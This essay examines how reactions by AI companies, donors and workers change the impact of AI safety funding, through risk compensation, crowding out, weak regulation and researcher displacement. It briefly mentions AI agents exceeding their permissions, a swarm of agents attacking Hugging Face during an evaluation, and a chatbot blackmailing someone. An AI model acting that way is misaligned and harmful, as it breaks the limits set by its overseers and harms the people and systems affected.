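# How reactions by companies, workers and rivals change the impact of AI safety work

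## What is an equilibrium effect, and what does a simple estimate of impact leave out?

AI safety work is research, policy and advocacy that aims to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause serious harm. The charities, companies, universities and governments that fund it want to know how much good a given project does. The simplest way to estimate this is to look at what the project changes and assume that everyone else carries on as before. But companies, workers and rivals often respond to safety work, and their responses can reduce the benefit, cancel it or add to it.

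Suppose a charity pays researchers to develop a training method that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer, rather than only answering questions) less likely to break their users' rules. A company adopts the method, and its current agent breaks fewer rules. The company is also developing a stronger agent, which it had planned to hold back until the summer because the agent kept exceeding its permissions. After using the method on this agent too, the company releases it in the spring. People now have a safer version of the agent they would have had anyway, but they also have a more powerful one several months early. The world is safer overall only if the first change reduces risk by more than the second increases it.

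The case is invented, but parts of it have real counterparts. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, partly because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safety rules also require it to halt further development of any model that reaches their highest level of cybersecurity risk until it has specified good enough safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*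 (2026). These examples show companies treating weak safeguards as a reason to wait, which means better safeguards can end the wait sooner. They don't show that a charity's method ever sped up a release.

The *direct effect* of a piece of safety work is the change in risk it would cause if nobody else changed their behaviour. In this case, it is the drop in rule-breaking by the agents the company was going to release, on the dates it had planned. The *equilibrium effect* is the change in risk that comes from others adjusting to the work until nobody wants to adjust further. The *counterfactual impact* is the sum of the two, or the difference in risk between the world with the work and the world without it.

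The definition includes "until nobody wants to adjust further" because each reaction can provoke another. Say the company brings its release forward by four weeks. A rival that fears losing customers moves its own release up by two weeks, the company responds by moving one more week, and the rival moves another half week. If each side always moves half as far as the other just did, the steps shrink towards zero, and the company ends up a little over five weeks early and the rival a little under three. Someone who counted only the company's first decision would miss a quarter of the company's shift and all of the rival's.

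### Partial and full counterfactuals

A full counterfactual already includes these effects, because it compares two whole worlds and the early releases happen in one of them. Equilibrium effects are therefore an objection only to partial counterfactual reasoning, which holds other people's behaviour fixed.

Partial counterfactuals vary in how many reactions they include. A donor who asks whether someone else would have funded the project considers how other donors would react, but assumes that the company, its rivals and the researchers would not change what they do. Even fairly careful methods leave out some reactions. Many donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, rank problems with a formula known as ITN, for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), an essay on how people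 may use a system more dangerously once it becomes safer, points out that this formula, at least as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presents it, rests on the implicit premise that everyone else chooses first and then you choose. The donor therefore treats the amount others put into a problem as fixed.

Reactions can matter even when a project is small. If the company will release its stronger agent as soon as rule-breaking falls below some threshold, a small improvement brings the release date forward a little, and a large improvement brings it forward a lot. The reaction to a small project is small in absolute terms, but it may undo the same *share* of the benefit as the reaction to a large one.

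### The offset rate

That share is the *offset rate*: the part of the direct effect that reactions undo, as a fraction of the whole direct effect. It gives a short formula, in which "total effect" is another name for counterfactual impact:

total effect = direct effect × (1 − offset rate)

A system might have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in the coming year, and a safety method might cut this to 8% if nobody reacted. The method's direct effect would be a reduction of 2 percentage points.

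| Offset rate | Total reduction in risk | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points | 8.8% |
| 100% | 2 × 0 = 0 points | 10% |
| 130% | 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 points | 10.6% |
| −20% | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 points | 7.6% |

If reactions offset 130% of the work's direct safety benefit, the world would have been safer without the work. An offset of −20% means the reactions add to the benefit, as they would if a rival saw the method and adopted it too.

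The formula can't predict how everyone will respond, because you have to know or guess their responses before you can calculate the offset rate. Anyone who puts the rate at 40% is making a claim about how companies behave, and needs evidence for it from elsewhere.

The bookkeeping is still useful for combining several reactions. If the company's cut to its own safety budget undoes 25% of the direct effect, an earlier release undoes 30%, and a rival's adoption of the method adds 15%, together the reactions undo 25 + 30 − 15 = 40% of the direct effect. The sum is correct only if each figure is a share of the same direct effect and no reaction is counted twice.

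The rate also depends on when you measure it. A month after the company adopts the method, it may not have released anything new, in which case the offset is zero. Trammell emphasizes this lag. Risk is lower until developers ramp up their systems in response, which is a real benefit. The lag also means that a researcher who sees no speed-up a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the long run.

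For some work, the rate is meaningless because there is no direct effect to take a percentage of. For example, publishing a demonstration that a popular agent breaks rules doesn't change the agent. All of the demonstration's value comes from what people do after seeing it, so the only sensible approach is to estimate the total effect outright.

### Who moves last

How large an offset can be depends on the order in which people act. Trammell shows this with small games between an AI company and outsiders who do safety work. In one version, the company decides how much safety work to do and how capable a system to build, and the outsiders then add their own safety work. This extra work makes a catastrophe less likely whatever the company chose. Nobody can react to it afterwards, so the offset rate is zero and the simple estimate is correct.

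If the outsiders act first, the company sees what they have done before it makes its own decisions, and it can respond by doing less safety work, building something more capable, or both. The outsiders' effort may then lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it. Trammell then leaves out the company's own safety work, so that the company chooses only how far to push capability, and finds that under some conditions this choice alone can more than cancel the benefit of the outsiders' work.

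Real life falls between these games. Trammell calls it "a messy dynamic game", in which people respond to one another after some delay. In the opening case, a method that arrives after the company has finished an agent and fixed its release date has its full direct effect on that agent. But the company may start planning the next one soon afterward. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, then released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. When releases come this close together, outsiders have the last move for a few weeks at most. Bigger decisions, such as how many safety researchers to employ, probably change more slowly, so any offset from them would take longer to appear.

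Companies could react, but that doesn't mean they will. A company that already releases everything as fast as it can cannot release anything sooner, and one commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that AI developers were holding back much at the time.

### Reactions that are easy to confuse

*Crowding out* happens when some people or organizations do less safety work because others do more. In the opening case, the company might cancel its own project on rule-breaking because the charity's method makes it unnecessary.

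*Displacement* happens when one person or sum of money takes a place that another would have filled, and the other goes elsewhere. If a charity funds research that a foundation was about to pay for, the foundation spends its money on its next choice, which might be almost as good or might have nothing to do with safety.

*Risk compensation* happens when a developer uses a safety gain to build or release something more dangerous. The early release of the stronger agent is an example.

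*Capability spillover* is the tendency of some safety work to also make AI systems more powerful, cheaper or easier to sell. An agent that follows its instructions is a better product even if the company keeps its original release date.

A single technique can have several of these effects at once. Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique makes models more reliable, so companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable ones, which is risk compensation. It may also have helped companies develop those capabilities, which Trammell treats separately as spillover. A firm limit on what a company may release would block the risk compensation, but the company would still have the better training technique.

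### Who does safety work, and who pays for it

These reactions depend a good deal on who does the work and what kind of work it is. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has roughly 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them do technical research. They train language models to behave well and to resist users who try to trick them, study a model's internal workings (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or design safeguards that hold even if a model turns out to be untrustworthy (control). A few do theory that no current product needs. The other 500 or so work on policy research, regulation, advocacy, forecasting and support for whistleblowers.

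The largest technical teams on its list are at the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), the nonprofit evaluator METR (31), and Google DeepMind and the nonprofit Apart Research (30 each). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together account for only about 90 of the 600. University groups mostly have between 3 and 20 people. These counts are rough, and probably low. A researcher at one university centre replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many people work on safety under other names.

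Charitable funding has grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grants platform, covers thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has allocated to catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation is second with an estimated $250 million, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the charity is not clearly separate from the company.

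Several charities often fund the same group. The research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Another donation to a group like that may free up a different donor's money. A donation can also bring in money from other donors. Manifund reports that the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making pool, on condition that other funders put in $10 million. If a donor's gift led Tallinn to contribute some of that money, the offset rate for the gift would be negative, unless he would otherwise have given the money to something just as good.

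Governments are also large funders. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as national institutes and programmes started up in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere. It is hard to say whether that still holds, because Manifund's totals exclude government budgets. The same study counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups, whose investors expect a return.

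AI companies' own spending on safety is the hardest part to see. Grant records miss it almost entirely, which may be why the genealogy finds far more scientific attention going to interpretability than its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The 2025 headcount lists all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff under interpretability. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, had to work from a rough estimate of staffing, and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. The Indian Express puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. One per cent of that is about $90 million, which exceeds what eight of Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in the whole year. A company's response to a grant can therefore be small relative to its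 own budget and still involve more money than the grant.

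## Would AI companies have paid for the same work anyway?

Even an AI company that cares only about profit will fund some safety research. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files, for example, can cost its developer sales and may lead to a lawsuit or a new law. If a charity pays for research the company would have funded, the company can spend its own money on something else, such as making its models more powerful.

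### The commercial spending equilibrium

A profit-seeking company compares what it would earn from one more dollar of safety work with what it would earn from one more dollar of capabilities work, meaning work that makes its models more powerful. The first dollars of safety spending go to the problems that cost it the most, so each further dollar earns less. The company keeps adding to its safety budget until

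earnings from the next dollar of safety work = earnings from the next dollar of capabilities work

Suppose a company earns $1.50 for every dollar it spends on capabilities work. It earns $2.50 on the first dollar of a certain kind of safety work, and that return falls by one cent with each million dollars of work done. The company will want $100 million of this safety work, because at that point the next safety dollar also earns $1.50. Now suppose outsiders supply $20 million of work that is just as useful to the company as its own. The company's first safety dollar then earns $2.30, and the company stops after spending $80 million. The total is still $100 million, so the outsiders have added no safety work, and the company has $20 million to spend elsewhere.

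That is full crowding out. The company might also cut its budget by less than the outsiders put in, or leave it alone:

| Crowding out | Company spends | Total safety work | Added by the outsiders' $20m | Company money freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $80m | $100m | $0 | $20m |
| Partial (40%) | $92m | $112m | $12m | $8m |
| None | $100m | $120m | $20m | $0 |

Full crowding out increases spending on capabilities only if a limited budget was holding that work back. A company that can raise as much as it likes has already funded every capabilities project that looks profitable, so it would pass the $20 million on to its shareholders. If managers give the safety team a fixed sum each year, the team will probably spend the saving on the next project on its list. Total safety work then rises to $120 million, but the company, not the donor, chooses what the extra $20 million funds.

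### How much money is at stake

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is a steep increase. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had about 90 technical safety researchers in total. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is a guess, the four companies would be spending $90 million a year. Coefficient Giving's increase from 2025 to 2026 is about $650 million, so even if all four companies responded by ending their safety research, they would offset only about 14% of the increase.

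I wouldn't put much weight on that 14%, though.

 The headcount is rough, and companies can also cancel increases that they had planned, which would not show up as a cut.

Small safety budgets limit the damage that freed money can cause. At the rate The Indian Express reported for the first half of 2026, $20 million would cover about ten hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs. Suppose a dollar of safety work lowers risk twenty times as much as a dollar of capabilities work raises it. If the outsiders' $20 million grant frees $20 million for capabilities work, the offset rate is 105%, which would make the grant slightly harmful. Of that, 100 percentage points come from the safety work the company dropped and 5 from the capabilities work it added.

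Published research can save several companies money at once. If five companies each save $20 million by using the same results, one grant frees $100 million for other uses, though the grant's direct effect would also reach all five. A donor who trusts one of them to use its money well may even count that company's saving as a benefit.

### Is outside work a real substitute?

A company rarely values a dollar of outside work exactly as much as a dollar of its own. Outsiders usually can't see its unreleased models or its users' logs, so the company may have to redo part of the research. Suppose a grant funds $20 million of outside work, and the company treats it as equivalent to $8 million of its own and cuts its budget by that amount. Whether the grant did any good depends on why the company values the work so little.

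If the researchers tested their method on outdated models, the work may be less useful, equivalent to only $8 million of spending. Together with the company's $92 million, that makes $100 million, and safety is no better than before. But the work may be worth the full $20 million for safety, with $12 million coming from protection against dangers that no customer would notice. The company has no commercial reason to pay for that protection itself, so the $12 million is a real gain.

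Outsiders may also displace a company's spending when they do better work than the company. If they can do for $20 million what would cost the company $30 million, the company may cut its budget by $30 million. A donor gains only from quality that the company would not have paid for, though there could be a lot of it. A company has good reason to reduce failures that show up in tests and complaints, but it might do so by training a model whose failures are harder to detect. Researchers who worry about catastrophe have more reason to look for those hidden failures.

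If a company would have paid for a method in 2028 and a charity delivers it in 2027, users get an extra year of protection. The charity should count only that year of protection as its impact, not the method's whole value.

### Research that every company can use

Suppose a research project costs $20 million and would be worth $6 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $30 million, but none of them will pay $20 million for a $6 million benefit. If a charity funds the project, it is not replacing money the companies would have spent.

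AI companies may often spend too little on safety research, because safety failures hurt the whole industry. When one company's chatbot can't solve a customer's problem, a rival can win the customer by showing that its own chatbot can. But when a chatbot blackmails someone, rivals have trouble proving that theirs are safer, because such failures are rare, and customers may lose trust in all of them. Each company therefore gets only part of the benefit of its own safety spending. Companies have more reason to pay for safety work that users quickly notice. For example, a developer can win customers from rivals with a model that refuses fewer harmless requests.

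Charity funding can still crowd out company funding when companies spend too little overall. If one of the five companies stood to gain $25 million itself from the $20 million project, it would pay for the project even though the other four would benefit for free. If a charity funded it instead, the charity's money would replace that company's money. The donor therefore needs to know whether any company would have paid for this particular project.

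AI companies sometimes pay for shared research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled research fund of over £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its backers, alongside charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences. The backers have not published their individual contributions. Without those figures and some idea of what the companies would have given alone, it is hard to say whether charitable money replaced company money or attracted it.

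### Outside work that makes company spending go further

A good test for hidden failures can show a company which of its safeguards work, so that it wastes less on the others. Suppose outsiders develop such a test, and it makes each safety dollar go 25% further for the company that wanted $100 million of safety work. The company now finds it worthwhile to buy safety work that would have cost $130 million at the old prices. This costs it $104 million, so the outsiders' test has raised its safety budget by $4 million.

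With other numbers, the company might cut its safety budget, because it needs less money to get the same result, but it would still end up with more safety than before. So a company that spends less on safety after outsiders publish something useful has not necessarily become less safe.

The amount of safety work that companies want also changes over time. For years they had little commercial reason to fund research on catastrophic risks, so charities probably displaced little of it. Then, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. After an incident like that, customers and governments are more likely to ask how a company contains its agents. Research on containment becomes something the company wants to buy, and a charity that keeps funding it is more likely to be replacing company money.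 (Work that prevents such incidents may also prevent the spending they would have prompted.)

### When a weak rule replaces a developer's own effort

A company can also rely on safety work by its business customers. Firms that adapt a general-purpose model for hospitals, lawyers or banks often make it safer for that use, and regulation can force them to do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how such a rule can make the final product less safe than having no rule would.

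In their model, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels. A developer then builds a general-purpose model and decides how safe to make it. Last, a specialist firm adapts the model for its own market and can make it safer still. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. In a simple example with an equal split, their profits are:

developer's profit = ½*s* − *d*²

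specialist's profit = ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Here *d* is the safety of the developer's model and *s* is the safety of the final product. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the added safety quadruples the cost.

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its revenue. The final product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

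Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product already reaches. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist will do this because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, since it takes half the revenue and pays nothing for safety. The final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

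A somewhat weaker rule would reduce safety more. The same equations imply that the developer stops investing once the floor passes 0.375, so a floor just above that reduces safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect.

This is a form of crowding out. With no rule, any safety the developer adds makes the final product safer and brings in revenue. With a floor of 0.49, the first 0.24 the developer adds only reduces the amount the specialist has to add, so the final product is no safer and the developer earns nothing from it.

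Stronger rules can avoid the problem. In the example, a floor above 0.5 can't make the product less safe than it was, but a floor that is too high will make the specialist abandon it. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues find that a rule on the developer alone never backfires. A rule on both firms can still backfire if the developer's floor is too low.

With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, the safety of the example product doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5, and the developer would expect this. The floors make the promise binding, which gives companies a reason to ask for such regulation.

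Laufer and colleagues prove that when the firms share revenue and have cost curves of this shape, at least one weak floor on the specialist backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. But these results are theoretical and use no data from AI companies, and the proofs cover one developer and one specialist with no competitors. The analysis also assumes that the specialist can't make the product less safe, but in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards.

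For a rule to backfire, the market must also already reward some safety. If neither firm would have invested in safety without the rule, the rule can't reduce their investment. A weak rule could therefore backfire if it covers errors that annoy hospital customers, but not if it covers disasters that no customer pays to prevent.

### Work that companies would not buy

Donors can look for research that AI companies would not have paid for anyway. Theory about AI systems that don't exist yet does little to help companies sell current products. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical safety research plausibly would not happen otherwise, so it adds to the total, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual impact.

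Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a research organisation that wants to automate part of the theory of alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Coefficient Giving as the sole initial funder. This is weak evidence that companies would not have paid, since Coefficient Giving may have offered the money before they had a reason to. If Resolution produces methods that work on commercial models, companies will have more reason to fund the next stage themselves.

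A company can't easily replace an independent investigation with its own, because readers have less reason to trust a company's report on itself. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, spent six days investigating the Hugging Face attack. They published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. But OpenAI had to give them access, so this kind of work depends on a company's cooperation even when the company doesn't fund it.

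Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised security inspections between leading AI companies. The prize will have little impact if two companies were about to start such inspections anyway, but it could matter a great deal if each was waiting for the other to go first.

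Campaigns for strict limits on AI, and research on how countries could verify a treaty, are probably the least likely to replace work that companies would have paid for, because companies have little reason to fund them. Companies may instead pay to oppose them. If a charity spends $10 million on a campaign and companies cancel its effect with $10 million of lobbying, the law stays the same, but the companies have $10 million less to spend on capabilities. The campaign may achieve more if lawmakers distrust the companies, or if a serious incident makes lawmakers look for a plan that is already prepared.

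## Where do people drawn in by safety concerns end up?

When someone takes a job at an AI safety organisation, the person who would otherwise have had it works somewhere else. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours called this the replaceability argument and based some of its early advice on it. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had never applied, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon who would have saved many of the same people, so her taking the job saves fewer than 100 additional lives.

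*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) withdrew 80,000 Hours' earlier suggestion that taking a job has almost no impact if someone else would otherwise have filled it. It also apologised for the claim, because it may have put people off useful jobs. An employer that loses its first choice may not find anyone else at the same salary, and if it does, the second choice may be much worse at the job. The runner-up who misses out can also do something useful elsewhere.

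### How many jobs does one more person add?

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses supply and demand to work out how many jobs come into being when one person joins a field. An extra person willing to do the work pushes pay down very slightly. Employers respond by creating some jobs, and some other workers respond by leaving or never joining. The number of jobs added is

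jobs added = *e_d* / (*e_d* + *e_s*)

When pay falls by 1%, employers expand their staff by *e_d* percent (the elasticity of demand), and the number of people willing to do the work shrinks by *e_s* percent (the elasticity of supply).

In a field with 1,000 researchers, where *e_d* is 1 and *e_s* is 1.5, one more entrant lowers pay by 0.04%. Employers then create 0.4 of a job, and 0.6 of a researcher leaves. These fractions are averages, so if 100 people enter, the field grows by about 40 and about 60 others end up elsewhere. A single entrant will usually change nobody's plans, but will occasionally lead an employer to open a new post.

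The answer is always between zero and one, and it varies a lot with how a field hires:

| How the field hires | Example | Jobs added by one entrant |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of places | UK medical training | About 0 |
| Workers can easily move to other fields | Banking | Less than 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | Charities | 0.5 to 1 |
| Employers take anyone good enough | GiveWell, a charity evaluator | Close to 1 |

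The last row describes what Kuhn calls threshold hiring in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. If an employer hires everyone above a certain standard, a good applicant doesn't take anyone else's place.

These are rough guesses, since economists have measured few of the elasticities for particular fields. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how the supply of nurses to a single hospital responds to pay. One found an elasticity of 1.3 to 3.8, and the other found 0.1. If *e_d* were 1, an extra nurse would add 0.2 to 0.4 of a job by the first estimate and 0.9 by the second.

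AI safety seems to fit several rows of the table. MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with established safety researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. With so few places, nearly every person who accepts an offer displaces another applicant.

Pay matters less to these trainees than to most workers. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of the alumni who answered would have taken part for no stipend. If that attitude carries over to permanent jobs, a fall in pay would drive few people away, and each entrant would raise total employment in the field by more than half a job. But this holds only if employers can use extra people. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found a bottleneck that made hiring extremely selective and kept promising candidates out.

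An experienced researcher who can supervise others, or someone who starts an organisation, may ease that bottleneck and so add more than one job. Marius Hobbhahn developed his research plans at MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told Bergal for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The supply-and-demand formula leaves out this kind of entrant because it takes employers' demand for workers as given.

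### When does displacement make the total effect negative?

Adding 0.4 of a safety researcher sounds like a modest success, but the total effect also depends on what the displaced 0.6 does next. Suppose each safety researcher lowers risk by 10 units a year. The direct effect of one entrant is then 10 units, and the field loses 6 of them when others leave. The rest depends on the next job:

| What the displaced people do | Effect of their new work | Total reduction in risk | Offset rate |
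|---|---|---|---|
| Other safety work, worth 8 units each | 4.8 units safer | 8.8 units | 12% |
| Work unrelated to AI | None | 4 units | 60% |
| Capabilities work that adds 0.5 units each | 0.3 units riskier | 3.7 units | 63% |
| Capabilities work that adds 10 units each | 6 units riskier | −2 units | 120% |

In this example, the entry backfires only if displaced people do, on average, more than two-thirds as much harm as a safety researcher does good. If only a third of them go into capabilities, each of those must do more than twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good. That seems unlikely for an ordinary engineer, because capabilities teams are already large and well funded, so one more person changes little. It is more plausible for someone with a rare talent for training large models.

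The effect also depends on what someone would have done instead of safety work. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm, so his choosing safety took nobody away from capabilities work. If he had been about to join a capabilities team, his choice would have had a second benefit, which would have been smaller the more likely the team was to hire a substitute.

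The competition for strong AI researchers suggests that companies would like to hire more of them. This weakens the argument people sometimes make for taking a capabilities job, that the company would otherwise just hire someone else. That argument holds only if the formula gives a number near zero for capabilities jobs. 80,000 Hours points out that a job that does a lot of harm would still do a lot even if half the effect disappeared.

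### Do safety-minded workers make AI companies cheaper to run?

People who care about safety may accept lower pay to work on it. If they do, an AI company pays less for its safety work and can spend the savings on making its models more powerful.

Suppose 40 safety researchers each accept $100,000 a year less than they could get for other work. The company saves $4 million a year, which would cover about two hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at its early 2026 rate. The saving would matter more if the company's reputation for safety also attracted engineers who work on capabilities. If 2,000 employees took the same pay cut, the company would save $200 million, or about four days of those costs. There is no good measurement of how much pay people give up, or whether they give up any at all, to work at companies that pay this well.

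*It will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian* makes a related argument about influence. It calls itself a joke article but says the dynamic it describes is real. A company wants enough safety-minded employees to look responsible to governments and the public, and would make real concessions to get them, such as delaying a release or paying for more testing. But each researcher asks only whether the company would be slightly safer if they joined, so the company can offer each of them a tiny concession and they all accept.

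As an invented example, suppose the reputation is worth $100 million to the company and takes 50 researchers to secure. The company would be willing to spend up to $2 million per researcher on extra safety measures, but it offers only $1,000. Each researcher reasons that $1,000 of extra safety is better than none, and the company gets its reputation for $50,000.

It may be a mistake to treat the other 49 decisions as fixed, because the researchers could ask for far more if they bargained together. The article suggests that a community that disapproves of joining such companies does some of this bargaining informally, by making the job less attractive.

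A commenter objected that the model has only one company. When several companies want the same researchers, they have to bid against each other, and a researcher can choose the company that makes the biggest concessions. This should help people with rare skills. It helps less when many new graduates are competing for a few posts, since companies can fill those posts without offering much.

Lower pay is also part of how a new entrant has an impact. In the supply-and-demand model, employers create the extra 0.4 of a job because pay has fallen. The entrant has some impact if the company spends its savings on a larger safety team, but not if it spends them on computing power.

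Differences between workers also matter. A company that could hire only people indifferent to catastrophe might fill the same posts at the same salaries, but get worse research and have nobody who objects when a manager wants to ignore the results. A sceptic would reply that objecting does little good if the company can easily replace the objector with someone who stays quiet.

OpenAI's history gives mixed evidence on how much influence employees have. In November 2023 almost all of its staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, and he returned within days. Employees had power, but they used it to bring Altman back rather than to demand more safety. Six months later Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control far more capable AI, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had publicly promised his team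 a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but the team sometimes struggled to get enough. So even a senior safety researcher at a leading company may have limited influence over its priorities.

### Where have safety trainees gone?

The most detailed figures come from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

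That last figure is uncertain because only 72 alumni (46%) responded and about 85 did not. If one in ten of the non-respondents had gone into capabilities, the true share would be about 6%. MATS originally published 7%, then corrected it by removing people who finished the programme later or replied after the cut-off date. Including two late replies from the right cohorts would make the share 4.1%.

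The survey also does not show how many alumni work for the companies building the most powerful models, because those on safety teams there generally chose the alignment category, according to MATS. Alignment and capabilities work can also be hard to separate. Three alumni reported capabilities work, including the late replies. MATS lists one of them on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model, and another in a job that combined pretraining with alignment.

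Later figures look similar but are no more conclusive. When recruiting for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded safety startups. A programme has an obvious interest in presenting such numbers well. MATS was more candid in an internal analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. It found that between 50% and 80% or more worked at safety organisations, depending on the cohort, and warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

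Safety training evidently does not guarantee a job at a leading AI company, at least within a few months. Most participants in the extension phase of one 2024 MATS cohort had planned to join such a company, but MATS's review found no clear case of one who had done so.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people, most of them already working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, what had most influenced their careers. According to Bergal, who works there, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that her team supported among their top four influences. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. She acknowledges that the sample was ad hoc, and that people answering a funder's questions may have had its grantees in mind. The survey is reasonable evidence that these programmes change careers, but poor evidence about how often they send people into capabilities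 work, because most respondents had not gone there.

None of these surveys measures displacement either. To do that, researchers would have to follow the applicants MATS turned down, especially those who narrowly missed a place. If most of them found other safety jobs, the fellowship would be displacing very few people. If they joined capabilities teams more often than the fellows did, the programme would have moved its fellows towards safety while some equally talented applicants it rejected went into other careers. Critics had raised a version of this worry by 2023, when MATS responded that it took seriously the risks of training more people than the field could employ and of encouraging people who end up advancing capabilities.

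### Do people drift from safety to capabilities?

In one well-known case, three former staff of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks and forecasts AI progress, founded Mechanize in 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and aims to eventually automate all human work. Epoch's funders included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so charitable money had helped to build expertise that the founders then used to advance AI.

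It's hard to say how much this sped anything up. Epoch was a forecasting group whose staff held a range of views about AI risk, so Mechanize's founders, who came from Epoch, may never have believed in slowing down. AI companies were also buying training environments from other suppliers, and Mechanize may have displaced some of them, just as a new safety researcher may displace another.

*Who aligns the alignment researchers* argues that the pull towards capabilities is systematic. Far more money is available for building AI than for making it safe, so a safety organisation that needs funding has a reason to take on capabilities work. The essay reports finding no organisation founded to advance capabilities that had drifted towards safety. The asymmetry is striking, but there are too few organisations to establish a general rule, and companies that do both are hard to classify.

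Individuals do sometimes move towards safety. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, another founder, turned his research to safety and in 2025 started LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI systems that are safe by design. Both changed their minds without a training programme, and both brought an authority that new graduates lack. But a few famous cases are weak evidence of what happens to the thousands of engineers whose moves go unreported.

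Much of the disagreement about careers now concerns safety-team jobs at leading AI companies. People who favour taking them point out that some experiments require access to unreleased models, and that whichever company builds the most powerful system will depend heavily on its own safety staff. New researchers may also learn faster there than on their own. Opponents reply that a company has many more people working on capabilities than on safety, and that the capabilities staff will use any safety result that helps them. A generous salary and company shares can also make it harder for an employee to judge the risks honestly, or to leave.

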